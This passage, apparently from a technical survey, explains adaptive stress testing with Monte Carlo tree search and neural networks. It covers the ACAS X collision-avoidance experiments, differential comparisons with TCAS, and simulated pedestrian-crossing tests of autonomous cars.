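The tree records the sequences of choices the adversary has tried. Its root is the start of the run, each branch is a choice, and each node is the situation after the choices that lead to it. For every node s, the algorithm stores the number of visits, N(s). For every choice a at that node, it stores the number of times it has tried the choice, N(s, a), and the average total reward from that point on, Q(s, a). The tree starts empty, and each simulated run adds one node in four stages: selection, expansion, rollout and backup.

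**Selection.** The run starts at the root and follows existing branches. At each node, the algorithm takes the choice with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

The square root is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant c. The bonus for a choice starts large, shrinks each time the search tries that choice, and grows slowly while the search tries others.

In the separation example with w = 2.5, suppose the search has made 30 choices at the root and each average equals its expected value when the rest of the run is left to chance.

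| First move | Times tried | Average reward | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down to level 1 | 15 | −5.49 | −5.02 | −0.73 |
| Stay at level 2 | 10 | −6.74 | −6.15 | −0.90 |
| Up to level 3 | 5 | −7.21 | −6.39 | 1.04 |

With c = 1, the next run moves down, which is the right first move. With c = 10, it moves up because that choice has the fewest visits. The averages differ because of the miss distance. With the infinite penalty, all three would be −∞. The constant c must suit the scale of the rewards. Lee and colleagues used c = 100 for aircraft, where a miss of 1,000 feet lowers the reward by 1,000 points. In the small example, c = 100 would make the search try all three moves almost equally often for a very long time.

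**Progressive widening.** The separation example has at most three choices at each node, but wind or a pilot's command can take any value in a range. If every visit to the root tried a new value, the search would never return to an old one, and the whole method would reduce to plain random sampling. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new choice at a node only while the number of existing choices is below

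k N(s)^α

Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. With these values, the first visit to a node creates a choice, the second reuses it, and the third creates another. The number of choices is limited to about 25 after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. After 2,000 visits to the root, each choice there has therefore had around six visits on average, but selection gives many more to the choices that score well.

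**Expansion.** When the run reaches a situation that isn't in the tree, the algorithm adds a node for it. It adds only one node per run, so the tree stays small compared with the number of possible futures. If 2,000 runs were spread evenly under these settings, the tree would be only three or four steps deep. Selection makes it deeper in promising areas, and a figure in the 2015 paper shows that a 1,000-run search produced a broad tree with a few long branches.

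In the **rollout** stage, the search finishes the run from the new node using random draws from the disturbance model. In a 50-step encounter, most of the steps may come from this stage. The final score depends partly on the new node but also heavily on luck, so the search needs several visits to distinguish a good choice from a lucky run.

Moss and colleagues replace these random draws with ones from a neural network that they trained beforehand to cause failures. The network receives only the distance to a failure or the rate at which that distance is changing, not the simulator's hidden state. The step rewards still use the original log-probabilities, so the definition of the best run stays the same even though the search tries different runs.

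**Backup.** The algorithm then updates the average for each choice it made in the tree. In the near miss 2-1-2-2 with w = 2.5, the three steps have rewards of −1.609, −0.223 and −0.693, and the ending has a penalty of 2.5. The first choice is updated with the full total of −5.026, the second with −3.416 and the third with −3.193, provided all three are already in the tree. If the first choice had an average of −5.60 over nine runs, its new average is −5.60 + 0.574/10, or −5.54.

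### Averages and the best run

The search favours branches with high average scores, although its goal is to find the single highest-scoring run. Suppose one of ten runs through branch A is a failure that scores −5 and the other nine are safe and score −50 each, while all ten runs through branch B score −20. Branch A has the best run, but its average is −45.5, so the search favours B until the exploration bonus sends enough runs back to A. Those runs can then concentrate on the part of A that contains the failure, which slowly raises A's average.

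When the penalty for safe runs is very large, a branch's average reward depends mainly on how often its runs fail. If the penalty is about 10,000 and the log-likelihoods of failures differ by perhaps 20 or 30, a branch in which 11% of runs fail averages about 100 points higher than one in which 10% fail. That outweighs any difference in likelihood between their failures. The search then spends most of its runs where failures are frequent, though the most probable failure may be elsewhere. Lowering the penalty would reduce this effect but might let a near miss score higher than every failure.

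Lee and colleagues handle the difference between averages and maxima by keeping a separate record of the best complete run. The record also preserves details that would otherwise be lost, since the tree stores only one new node from each run and the best run probably ends with a long random rollout.

After each batch of simulations, the 2015 version committed to the first choice with the highest average, then searched again from the next step until the run ended. It couldn't undo a poor early choice. The journal version searches from the start every time and returns the best run it has seen. A tester could also keep the best failure separately from the best run overall, so that a near miss could never displace a failure in the final result, even if the miss penalty were too small.

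### Choosing seeds instead of disturbances

The tree search has to return to earlier situations, but many simulators can't save or restore their state. The aircraft avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with internal memory that they couldn't read. They solved this by letting the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator.

A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation that begins with a seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. Before each step, the algorithm gives the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the wind, the pilot's commands and any other disturbances from their usual distributions, then moves forward one step. It returns the density of the disturbances it drew, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The algorithm needs no other information. To revisit a situation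 12 steps into a run, it resets the simulator and replays the 12 seeds that led there.

Lee and colleagues call this version of the search MCTS-SA, where SA stands for seed-action. It identifies each node by its sequence of seeds and proceeds as follows:

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree.
2. At each node in the tree, add a random new seed if progressive widening allows it. Otherwise choose the existing seed with the highest selection score.
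3. Run the simulator for one step with that seed, and repeat until the sequence of seeds is not in the tree.
4. Add a node for that sequence and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Update the averages along the path, and store the full sequence of seeds if its total reward is the highest so far.

MCTS usually has to allow for several random outcomes after each choice. Here each choice is a seed that fixes the outcome, so the tree needs only one next state per seed. Each node is identified by its history, which is the sequence of seeds that led to it. The miss distance is the closest approach so far, so it depends on the whole run, and an ordinary state would need an extra variable to record it. The sequence of seeds determines both the miss distance and anything the software has stored in its memory.

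However, the tree search repeats work because it never combines two histories that lead to the same situation. In the separation example, the paths 2-1-2 and 2-2-2 both leave the aircraft at level 2 with one step to go. If the miss penalty ignores the earlier levels, the best continuation is the same for both. Dynamic programming computes it once, while the tree search has to learn it separately for each path. Corso and colleagues note that a simulator with continuous states rarely visits the same state twice, so the search repeats little work in practice.

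Seeds also limit which disturbances the adversary can use, because a uniformly random seed produces a draw from the normal disturbance model and the search can only choose among those draws. Among 320 draws from a normal distribution, on average fewer than one is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Nodes deeper in the tree have far fewer seeds and so a narrower range of disturbances. A failure that needs several extreme disturbances in a row is nearly as hard to reach as by plain simulation, unless the miss distance shows progress after each one. In the earlier example of ten pushes, a node needs about four seeds on average to include a downward push, so a search that can recognize each useful push does not have to wait for a one-in-a-million run.

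The same limitation lowers the likelihood of the run that the search returns. In the true most likely failure, any disturbance that plays no part in the failure takes its most probable value, but a seed-based search gives those disturbances random values. A random draw from a normal distribution has a log-density 0.5 below the peak on average. With three such inputs per step over 50 steps, the total log-density is 75 lower on average, a factor of about 10³² in density. The search can recover some of this loss by selecting better seeds, but only for the steps the tree covers. The returned run may show the right cause of a failure but have a likelihood far below the maximum, and some of its unusual behaviour may be noise unrelated to the failure.

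Corso and colleagues describe two alternatives to seeds for simulators that let the tester set disturbances directly. Delmas and colleagues replaced the continuous range of disturbances with a few representative values, which can include the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues divided the range into regions, used MCTS to choose a region for each step, and used a numerical optimizer to find the best values inside the chosen regions. The optimizer needs many extra simulations for every new node, and Zhang and colleagues found that how they split the computing budget between MCTS and the optimizer was critical.

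If seed 41 produces a dangerous gust, seed 42 is no more likely than any other to produce a similar one, so the search can't improve a good seed by adjusting it slightly. Replay works only if every random process in the simulator uses the seeded generator. If a component took a random number from the computer's clock, the same seeds would lead to different runs. The tester can detect this fault by running one sequence twice. An update to the simulator can also change the result, for instance by making an extra random draw before the wind is set. A tester who wants to repeat a failure after fixing the software should therefore save the disturbances as well as the seeds.

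### Running cost

Nearly all the computing time goes into the simulator. Lee and colleagues give the total as proportional to

number of runs × (time for a reset + average number of steps × time per step)

A search with 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps each makes at most 100,000 simulator steps. At a hundredth of a second per step, this takes about 17 minutes. With a detailed driving simulator that needs a full second per step, searching from a single starting state would take nearly 28 hours.

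Each run begins from the start, even when its first steps repeat those of many earlier runs. A simulator that could save its state would avoid this repetition, but that would save little computation if the tree is only a few steps deep, because each run still needs a new rollout. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) describes a method that reduces the computation for each test by changing the trajectory incrementally with partial simulations. It searches for any failure, whatever its probability, so it doesn't need to compare the likelihoods of complete runs.

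The tester can stop MCTS after any run and take the best result so far, which is why Moss and colleagues call it an "anytime" algorithm. Corso and colleagues list a limit on computing time and a target score as possible stopping rules. Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of runs in most of their tests.

### What convergence guarantees

MCTS with progressive widening converges to the best solution as the number of runs grows without limit, a result that Lee and colleagues cite from earlier work. Convergence depends on the exploration bonus, which keeps sending runs to rarely visited parts of the tree, and on progressive widening, which keeps adding choices. The best solution is the one with the highest reward as the tester has defined it, so if the penalty is too small, more runs bring the search closer to a near miss rather than a failure.

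The guarantee doesn't specify how many runs are needed to get close to the best answer. A search can find one failure early, spend most of its budget on similar runs, and never reach a more probable failure that begins with a different choice. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can converge locally in this way. A misleading miss distance makes this more likely, because the search may reject the start of the most likely failure if the vehicles move apart at first.

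The tester can reduce this risk by repeating the search with different random seeds and values of c. If several searches return the same kind of failure, the tester has some reason to trust the result, though using the same miss distance may bias all the searches in the same way.

Koren and colleagues write that the most likely failure, τ*, gives an upper bound on the likelihood of all the others, since none can be more probable. A search that stops early may return a less likely failure, whose probability is only a lower bound on that of τ*. If the search returns a failure with probability 10⁻⁹, for example, one with probability 10⁻⁴ may still exist.

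A search that finds no failure is even less conclusive. When MCTS returned an aircraft encounter without an NMAC, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had missed one or whether none was possible from that starting state.

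## Experiments on aircraft collision avoidance software

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Large airliners and cargo aircraft must carry equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision, and most have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since 1993. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop ACAS X as a successor because TCAS would give many more needless warnings as air traffic grows.

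The textbook encounter is a much smaller version of the problem that ACAS X solves. ACAS X and TCAS both track nearby aircraft and issue a resolution advisory, an instruction about how fast to climb or descend, when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. TCAS relies on hand-written rules. The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters as a Markov decision process in which the software can't observe the exact state, and they used dynamic programming to compute the best advisory.

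The mildest advisories only forbid a climb or a descent. A standard advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A strengthened one calls for 2,500 feet per minute and can only follow a weaker advisory in the same direction. The software can also reverse an advisory. The systems on different aircraft exchange messages so that two pilots don't both climb or both descend.

Plain simulation had already shown that ACAS X prototypes were safer than TCAS. In 2015 Lee and colleagues cited results from 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were 0.8% as frequent with TCAS as with no system, and 0.28% with ACAS X. The stress tests were meant to show what the remaining NMACs looked like.

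### The simulator

The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the tree search had to work with seeds. Every aircraft in an encounter carried the same system. The team tested ACAS Xa, the version that directly replaces TCAS, in three set-ups.

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft | ACAS X and TCAS compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | ACAS Xa 0.8.5 | ACAS Xa 0.8.5 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 and TCAS II 7.1 |
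| Starting states | 100 | 100 | 2,700 in each direction |
| Search iterations | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Maximum steps | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each step lasts one second. The two-aircraft encounters come from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar data covering the whole US airspace. One part of the model puts the aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together. The other part describes how pilots change speed, vertical rate and turn rate each second, and the adversary's seeds determine these changes.

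Once an advisory appears, the simulated pilot keeps flying as intended for five seconds and then follows it exactly. If the advisory changes, the pilot follows the old one for another three seconds. The adversary still controls the climb or descent during the first five seconds, and it controls speed and turns throughout the run.

The sensors have no noise, so the search can't find a failure that begins with a noisy measurement, although Lee and colleagues list surveillance noise among the reasons why no system can eliminate NMACs. The software can still misjudge an encounter, because it has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitudes it receives in steps of 25 feet.

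### Encounters between two aircraft

The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting states. The later journal article gives the same figure and some of the same example trajectories, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The 18% is the share of starting states from which the search found an NMAC. It is far higher than the chance of an NMAC in an ordinary encounter. That chance was about 0.017% for ACAS Xa 0.10.3 over almost six million encounters from the same Lincoln Laboratory model, according to FAA figures in Lee and colleagues' journal article. The search's success rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 starting states, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 27%.

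Several of the NMACs involved aircraft that crossed in altitude just after an advisory. One such encounter took place between 2,000 and 2,800 feet:

1. The two aircraft turn towards each other, and aircraft 1 makes two vertical manoeuvres before any advisory appears.
2. ACAS X tells the pilot of aircraft 1 to climb.
3. During this pilot's five-second delay, the aircraft cross in altitude, leaving aircraft 1 below the other.
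4. The pilot now obeys and climbs towards aircraft 2.
5. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot takes another three seconds to respond, and an NMAC follows 36 seconds into the encounter.

An aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute covers 125 feet in five seconds, which is more than the 100-foot vertical limit for an NMAC. An advisory that is correct at the start of the delay can therefore be wrong by the end. The pilot model assumes an acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity for a standard advisory, so recovering by changing from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to an equally fast descent takes about six seconds, plus the three-second delay.

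The trajectory has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the encounter model, which Lee and colleagues use only as a relative measure of likelihood. They stress that the delay was only one of the causes, since the turns shortened the time available and the earlier vertical manoeuvres put the aircraft at similar altitudes. Nearly all the NMACs they found had several causes.

In another encounter with a similar crossing, one aircraft turned fast, at about 1.5 times the standard rate, while the other descended rapidly. It ended in an NMAC after 48 seconds, with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In a third kind of encounter, the pilot moved opposite to the advisory during the delay before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and only very aggressive manoeuvres led to an NMAC.

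The last main kind of failure began with two aircraft flying level at different altitudes. Just as they were about to pass, one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude, leaving too little time for any advisory to work. Lee and colleagues warn that their simulator exaggerates the chance of such manoeuvres. The real system issues a traffic alert, which tells the pilot that another aircraft is nearby, well before it advises a manoeuvre. The simulator doesn't model the effect of this alert, so its pilots keep flying as if they were unaware of the other aircraft.

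Because of this omission, the adversary's reward for a sudden manoeuvre is too high if alerted pilots would rarely make one. From some starting states, the search may therefore return a sudden manoeuvre even if another failure would be more likely under a better pilot model. Designers could respond to such a result by making ACAS X intervene earlier, which would cause more needless advisories in ordinary flights.

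### Encounters among three aircraft

With three aircraft, the search found NMACs from 25 of the 100 starting states. These encounters were more artificial, because the simulator placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle and pointed them towards its centre, which they would all reach after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The success rate was seven percentage points higher than with two aircraft, but that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about six. It also doesn't measure how much danger a third aircraft adds, because the starting states came from a different model and the search had half as many iterations.

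The most informative failure came from the coordination messages. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each pair agrees which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of agreements. In six of them, one aircraft passes above the other two and one passes below them. The middle aircraft receives conflicting messages, so it stays level.

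In the remaining two combinations, the agreements form a circle. Aircraft A passes above B, B passes above C, and C passes above A. All three then receive conflicting messages, and no aircraft is left to go around the others. In the trajectory the search found, ACAS X gave all three pilots an advisory with the same vertical rate. They obeyed, the aircraft drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and an NMAC followed after 38 seconds.

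The ACAS X developers already knew about this issue when Lee and colleagues showed them the result, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working to fix it. The search had therefore found a real design weakness without using any knowledge of the coordination logic. The case is also more useful to an engineer than one caused by a last-second swerve, because the pilots followed their instructions and the instructions were at fault.

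This trajectory has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, about 10¹¹ times that of the altitude-crossing example. This ratio doesn't measure how much more common coordination failures are, because the densities cover different numbers of pilots over different lengths of time, and each search takes its starting state as given. The number of random inputs also varies within a run, since an advisory replaces the pilot's random vertical command with a fixed response.

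In another three-aircraft encounter, one aircraft was between a second below it and a third descending from above. ACAS X told the middle aircraft to cross the altitude of one of the others rather than stay between them, and an NMAC followed after 39 seconds. Lee and colleagues called this scenario "somewhat unfair as a test case" and doubted that a satisfactory way out existed.

### Plain simulation with the same computing time

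Lee and colleagues also compared their tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Both methods had the same computing time, and each returned the best run it found. Comparing them at equal time is fairer than at an equal number of runs, because the tree search spends some of its time maintaining the tree.

The 2015 paper plots results for times up to about 2,500 seconds. The tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while the journal article reports that plain simulation found none at any time tested. The tree search also returned runs with higher total rewards. This is strong evidence that guidance helps on this problem, but plain simulation is a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show whether tree search is better than other guided methods, such as importance sampling.

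The tree search found NMACs in the same set of encounters where plain simulation found none, so plain simulation's failure was clearly due to the method. The 2,000-iteration search found no NMACs from 82 of the starting states, but these states may still lead to one. Longer searches found NMACs that shorter ones missed, so 18 is best read as a minimum.

A longer search could find failures in some of these undecided cases, but it could never prove that a case is safe. Several groups have applied formal verification to ACAS X, but generally to its core parts and with simpler models of aircraft and pilots, so their proofs don't carry over directly to the complete program in this simulator.

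### Searching two simulators at once

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS also needs to know whether ACAS X fails in encounters that TCAS would handle safely. A tester could look for such cases by finding ACAS X failures and replaying them with TCAS, but because the search itself would not use TCAS's behavior, it might concentrate on encounters where both systems fail.

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues presented a method that searches two simulators together. The simulators are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline. Both receive the same seed before each step. The seed produces the same pilot commands in both simulators until the two systems issue different advisories. The aircraft then follow different paths, and the same seed may produce different commands.

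The adversary receives a reward when the first simulator ends in an NMAC and the second ends safely. Over a whole run, its total reward is

G = E₁ − E₂ + Σ (log ρ₁ + log ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of the disturbances in the two simulators at each step. E₁ is the constant R_E if the first simulator ends in an NMAC, and −d₁ if it ends safely with a miss distance of d₁. E₂ follows the same rule for the second simulator. A simulator that has finished adds no further reward while the other continues.

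| System under test | Baseline | E₁ − E₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NMAC | Safe | R_E + d₂ |
| NMAC | NMAC | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| Safe | NMAC | −R_E − d₁ |

The pair of simulators works like one larger simulator that takes a seed and returns a reward, so the tree search needs no changes. However, the reward isn't always highest for the most likely failure of the kind the tester wants.

One problem is that the reward counts likelihood twice while the two runs agree. Before they separate, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, so each step adds 2 log ρ for a single set of pilot commands. Suppose one failure needs a single event with probability 0.01 before the runs separate. The event's log probability is added once for each simulator, which lowers the reward by 9.2. A second failure needs events with a combined probability of 0.005, but they occur in the first simulator after the separation, while the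 events in the second simulator are nearly certain. This lowers the reward by only 5.3, so the second failure ranks higher even though it is half as probable.

The miss distance causes a larger problem. In ordinary adaptive stress testing, every failure has the same terminal reward, so failures are ranked by likelihood alone. Here, the reward for a failure also increases with d₂, the distance by which the aircraft miss each other in the baseline TCAS run. The densities of the three ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues describe in the journal article differ by a factor of up to about 10¹⁵. That is only 35 points of log-likelihood, or 70 if the whole difference counts in both simulators. With distances in feet, an extra 70 feet of separation in the TCAS run also adds 70 points to the reward.

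The formula therefore doesn't support the claim in both papers that the method finds the most likely differential failure. It favours failures in which the baseline keeps the aircraft far apart. A pair of runs without any NMAC can also outscore a differential failure if R_E is too small. With R_E = 0 and equal likelihoods, a pair of safe runs with miss distances of 600 and 3,000 feet scores 2,400, while a pair in which ACAS X fails and TCAS leaves 800 feet scores 800. Giving every safe baseline run the same reward and making R_E large enough would solve both problems with the miss distance, but the formula would still count the likelihood twice.

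According to the conference paper, the reward also included a heavy penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerates strongly against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about such failures and wanted to see others. The penalty biased the search against these failures, however likely they were. The journal article reports the same results without mentioning the penalty.

### Failures of one system but not the other

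Each search took three hours on a single processor, about twice as long as an ordinary search. Searching from all 2,700 starting states would take one processor 8,100 hours, or more than 11 months. Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each starting state, 27,000 in total.

With ACAS X under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 of these runs, from 10 starting states, contained an NMAC. In one encounter, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. At that speed, the vertical gap shrinks by 700 feet during the pilots' five-second delay. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed before they could. It then strengthened an advisory in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely.

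In other ACAS X failures, TCAS succeeded because it warned the pilots earlier. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a deliberate trade-off in ACAS X, which waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts. The delay can leave too little time when an aircraft climbs or descends very fast. They judged all the failures to be rare in practice. In one, the aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning back, and it was unclear how they could have reached those positions.

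The journal article adds the reverse experiment, with TCAS under test and ACAS X as the baseline. Another 2,700 searches found 39 runs with an NMAC, from 22 starting states. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at about the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed. By the time the pilots responded, following the advisories brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and an NMAC. ACAS X gave its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better method of estimating vertical rates may explain the difference.

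In another failure, TCAS advised the aircraft to cross in altitude, then changed the advisory shortly before they crossed. They would probably have passed safely if TCAS had kept its first advisory. Developers can use examples like this one to decide which part of the logic to examine, even if the search has not found the most likely failure.

### How much the counts can support

The journal article describes the second count as 39.3% higher than the first and calls the result "reassuring" because larger simulation studies also found ACAS X safer. The counts alone are weak evidence that ACAS X is safer. If both systems were equally likely to produce such runs and all 67 runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28 would occur about 22% of the time.

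The runs are not independent, because each search returned its ten best runs, which can share many seeds and differ only in minor details. A single unusual starting state could contribute up to ten NMACs. The ACAS X failures averaged 2.8 runs per starting state, and the TCAS failures averaged 1.8.

Counting starting states instead of runs avoids this problem and widens the difference to 22 versus 10. If the starting states are independent and the two systems are equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1 to 5, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

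Even a precise ratio would reflect how often the search succeeded, not just how safe the two systems are. The miss distance may guide the search towards one system's failures better than the other's. The penalty for manoeuvring against an advisory may also have reduced the ACAS X count. If the reverse experiment didn't use the same penalty, the comparison favoured ACAS X.

The FAA's ordinary simulations, which the journal article summarizes, provide much stronger evidence. They estimate the probability of an NMAC directly by testing each system on encounters from the same three datasets.

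| Dataset | Encounters | NMAC probability with TCAS | NMAC probability with ACAS X | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lincoln Laboratory encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

If every encounter has equal weight, the first row corresponds to about 1,300 NMACs with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS X. The difference is more than five times its standard error, even without counting the precision gained by testing both systems on the same dataset. The differential searches are more useful for showing when ACAS X does worse, which may not show up in an average over millions of encounters.

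### ACAS X since the experiments

RTCA, a US organization that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certifying it. They worked on the ACAS X validation team and had reported their findings to the developers, so the tests were part of the system's development rather than an outside audit.

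Airlines were slow to adopt the new system. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), the agency's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. By September 2023, no manufacturer had applied for certification under it, although the FAA had stopped accepting new TCAS II applications in March 2022. European rules still required TCAS II, and regulators were working on a change to allow ACAS Xa.

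Other versions of ACAS X were in development for large drones, small drones and helicopters. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes later tests of a prototype for small drones flying beyond their operator's sight. These tests used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

ACAS X regained regulators' attention after a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but didn't issue a resolution advisory because of its altitude limits. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The stress tests couldn't have produced this encounter because every simulated aircraft carried a working collision avoidance system.

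The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that newer systems could have significantly reduced the risk. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to NTSB's board, reports better alerts from ACAS Xa than from TCAS II. In February 2026, NTSB (2026) sent its report and recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must currently carry TCAS, to require retrofits for existing ones, and to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue advisories at lower altitudes.

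Congress considered the ALERT Act, but the NTSB objected that it would only set up a committee to develop recommendations on ACAS Xa for selected aircraft. In July 2026, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy called for action on all 50 of the board's safety recommendations (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Lawmakers had by then left for their August recess without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill (de Vries, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*).

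## Comparisons of search methods on simulated road vehicles

The aircraft tests compared Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) only with plain random simulation. Researchers have since compared guided search methods with one another on simulated cars, keeping the simulator and the definition of failure the same. The early comparisons all use the same small problem, in which a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian walks into the road.

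### Tree search against a neural network

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019, first presented in 2018) adapted the method from aircraft to cars. The simulated car travels at 25 mph on a two-lane road with no other vehicles. A modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the car. The IDM is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow, so the car brakes, but it ignores anyone who hasn't stepped into the road yet. The team knew about this flaw and left it in.

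At each step, the adversary chooses two components of acceleration for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. Each of these six numbers has a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance of 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for the rest. The most probable outcome is therefore that the pedestrian keeps walking at a steady speed and the car's measurements are exact.

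The reward has three cases:

- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the final distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out without a collision
- −log(1 + M) for any other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance of the step's disturbances from their mean. This step reward is an even rougher substitute for the log-likelihood than the plain distance, because log(1 + M) flattens out as M grows. One step with M = 8 followed by one with M = 0 gets the same total penalty, log 9, as two steps with M = 2, even though the second pair is about 10¹² times as likely. The reward therefore penalizes a few extreme disturbances far too lightly.

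The tree search chose seeds, as in the aircraft tests, and ran for 2,000 iterations of up to 100 steps each. The other method, deep reinforcement learning, used a neural network that takes each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The adversary draws its disturbances from this distribution. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more probable.

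| Scenario | MCTS: simulator steps | MCTS: score | MCTS: score without sensor noise | Network: simulator steps | Network: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| 2. One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3. Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

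Koren and colleagues concluded that the network found more likely failures than the tree search did, with less than 1% of the simulator steps. That figure is wrong for the second scenario, where the network used 43% as many steps. The tree search's step counts are also inflated, because the team averaged the steps over 100 searches and then multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. They describe no such multiplication for the network.

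A single tree search took an average of 4.91 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16.1 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the network needed about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. These ratios are rough because the tree search's count stops at its first collision, while the network's continues until training converges.

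The network's collisions scored higher than the tree's in all three scenarios. The tree search found collisions but did almost nothing to make them more likely, and its scores were no better than chance. A hundred steps of purely random disturbances would score about −119 with one pedestrian and −147 with two, while the tree search scored −131 in the first scenario and −161 in the third.

Much of the tree search's disadvantage came from the seeds. Each seed determines both movement and sensor noise, so the tree search cannot keep a useful movement without also keeping its noise, whereas the network can learn to set the noise close to zero. Leaving the noise out of the tree search's score shrinks the gap in the first scenario from 69 points to 9. The network also received positions and velocities directly, while the tree search had only the seeds it had used. The experiment therefore partly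 compares seeds with direct control, and a tree search that chose the disturbances themselves might have done better.

The second scenario provides the clearest evidence for the network because the best possible score is roughly known. A pedestrian who simply keeps walking should be hit, so the maximum is close to zero. The network scored −1.7 and the tree −38. This was also the only scenario in which the team blamed the car, and they suggested extending its sensing beyond the kerb. In the others, a pedestrian turned into the car's path, which left a designer nothing to fix, so the team proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible.

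### One network for many starting positions

The values in a search tree apply to only one starting state, so a tester who changes the pedestrian's starting position has to search again. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so training from one start can also improve its choices from another. But training adjusts the network in small steps and may settle on a failure that small changes can't improve, whereas MCTS with progressive widening is guaranteed to reach the best run eventually.

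Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a single network on a range of starting conditions. The car started between 26 and 44 m from the crossing, and the pedestrian between 2 and 6 m from the reference point on the road. Their starting speeds and the pedestrian's sideways position also varied. The network was recurrent, which means it carries a memory from step to step. It received only the starting state and its own previous disturbances, so it no longer needed access to the simulator's internal state.

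To compare solvers, they split the range of each of the five starting quantities in half, giving 32 regions. They ran the older methods separately from the centre of each region. The step reward was now −M, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2018.

| Solver | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average score of collisions | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCTS | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
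| Original network, one per start | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| General network, from the same 32 starts | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| General network, best of several starts in each region | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

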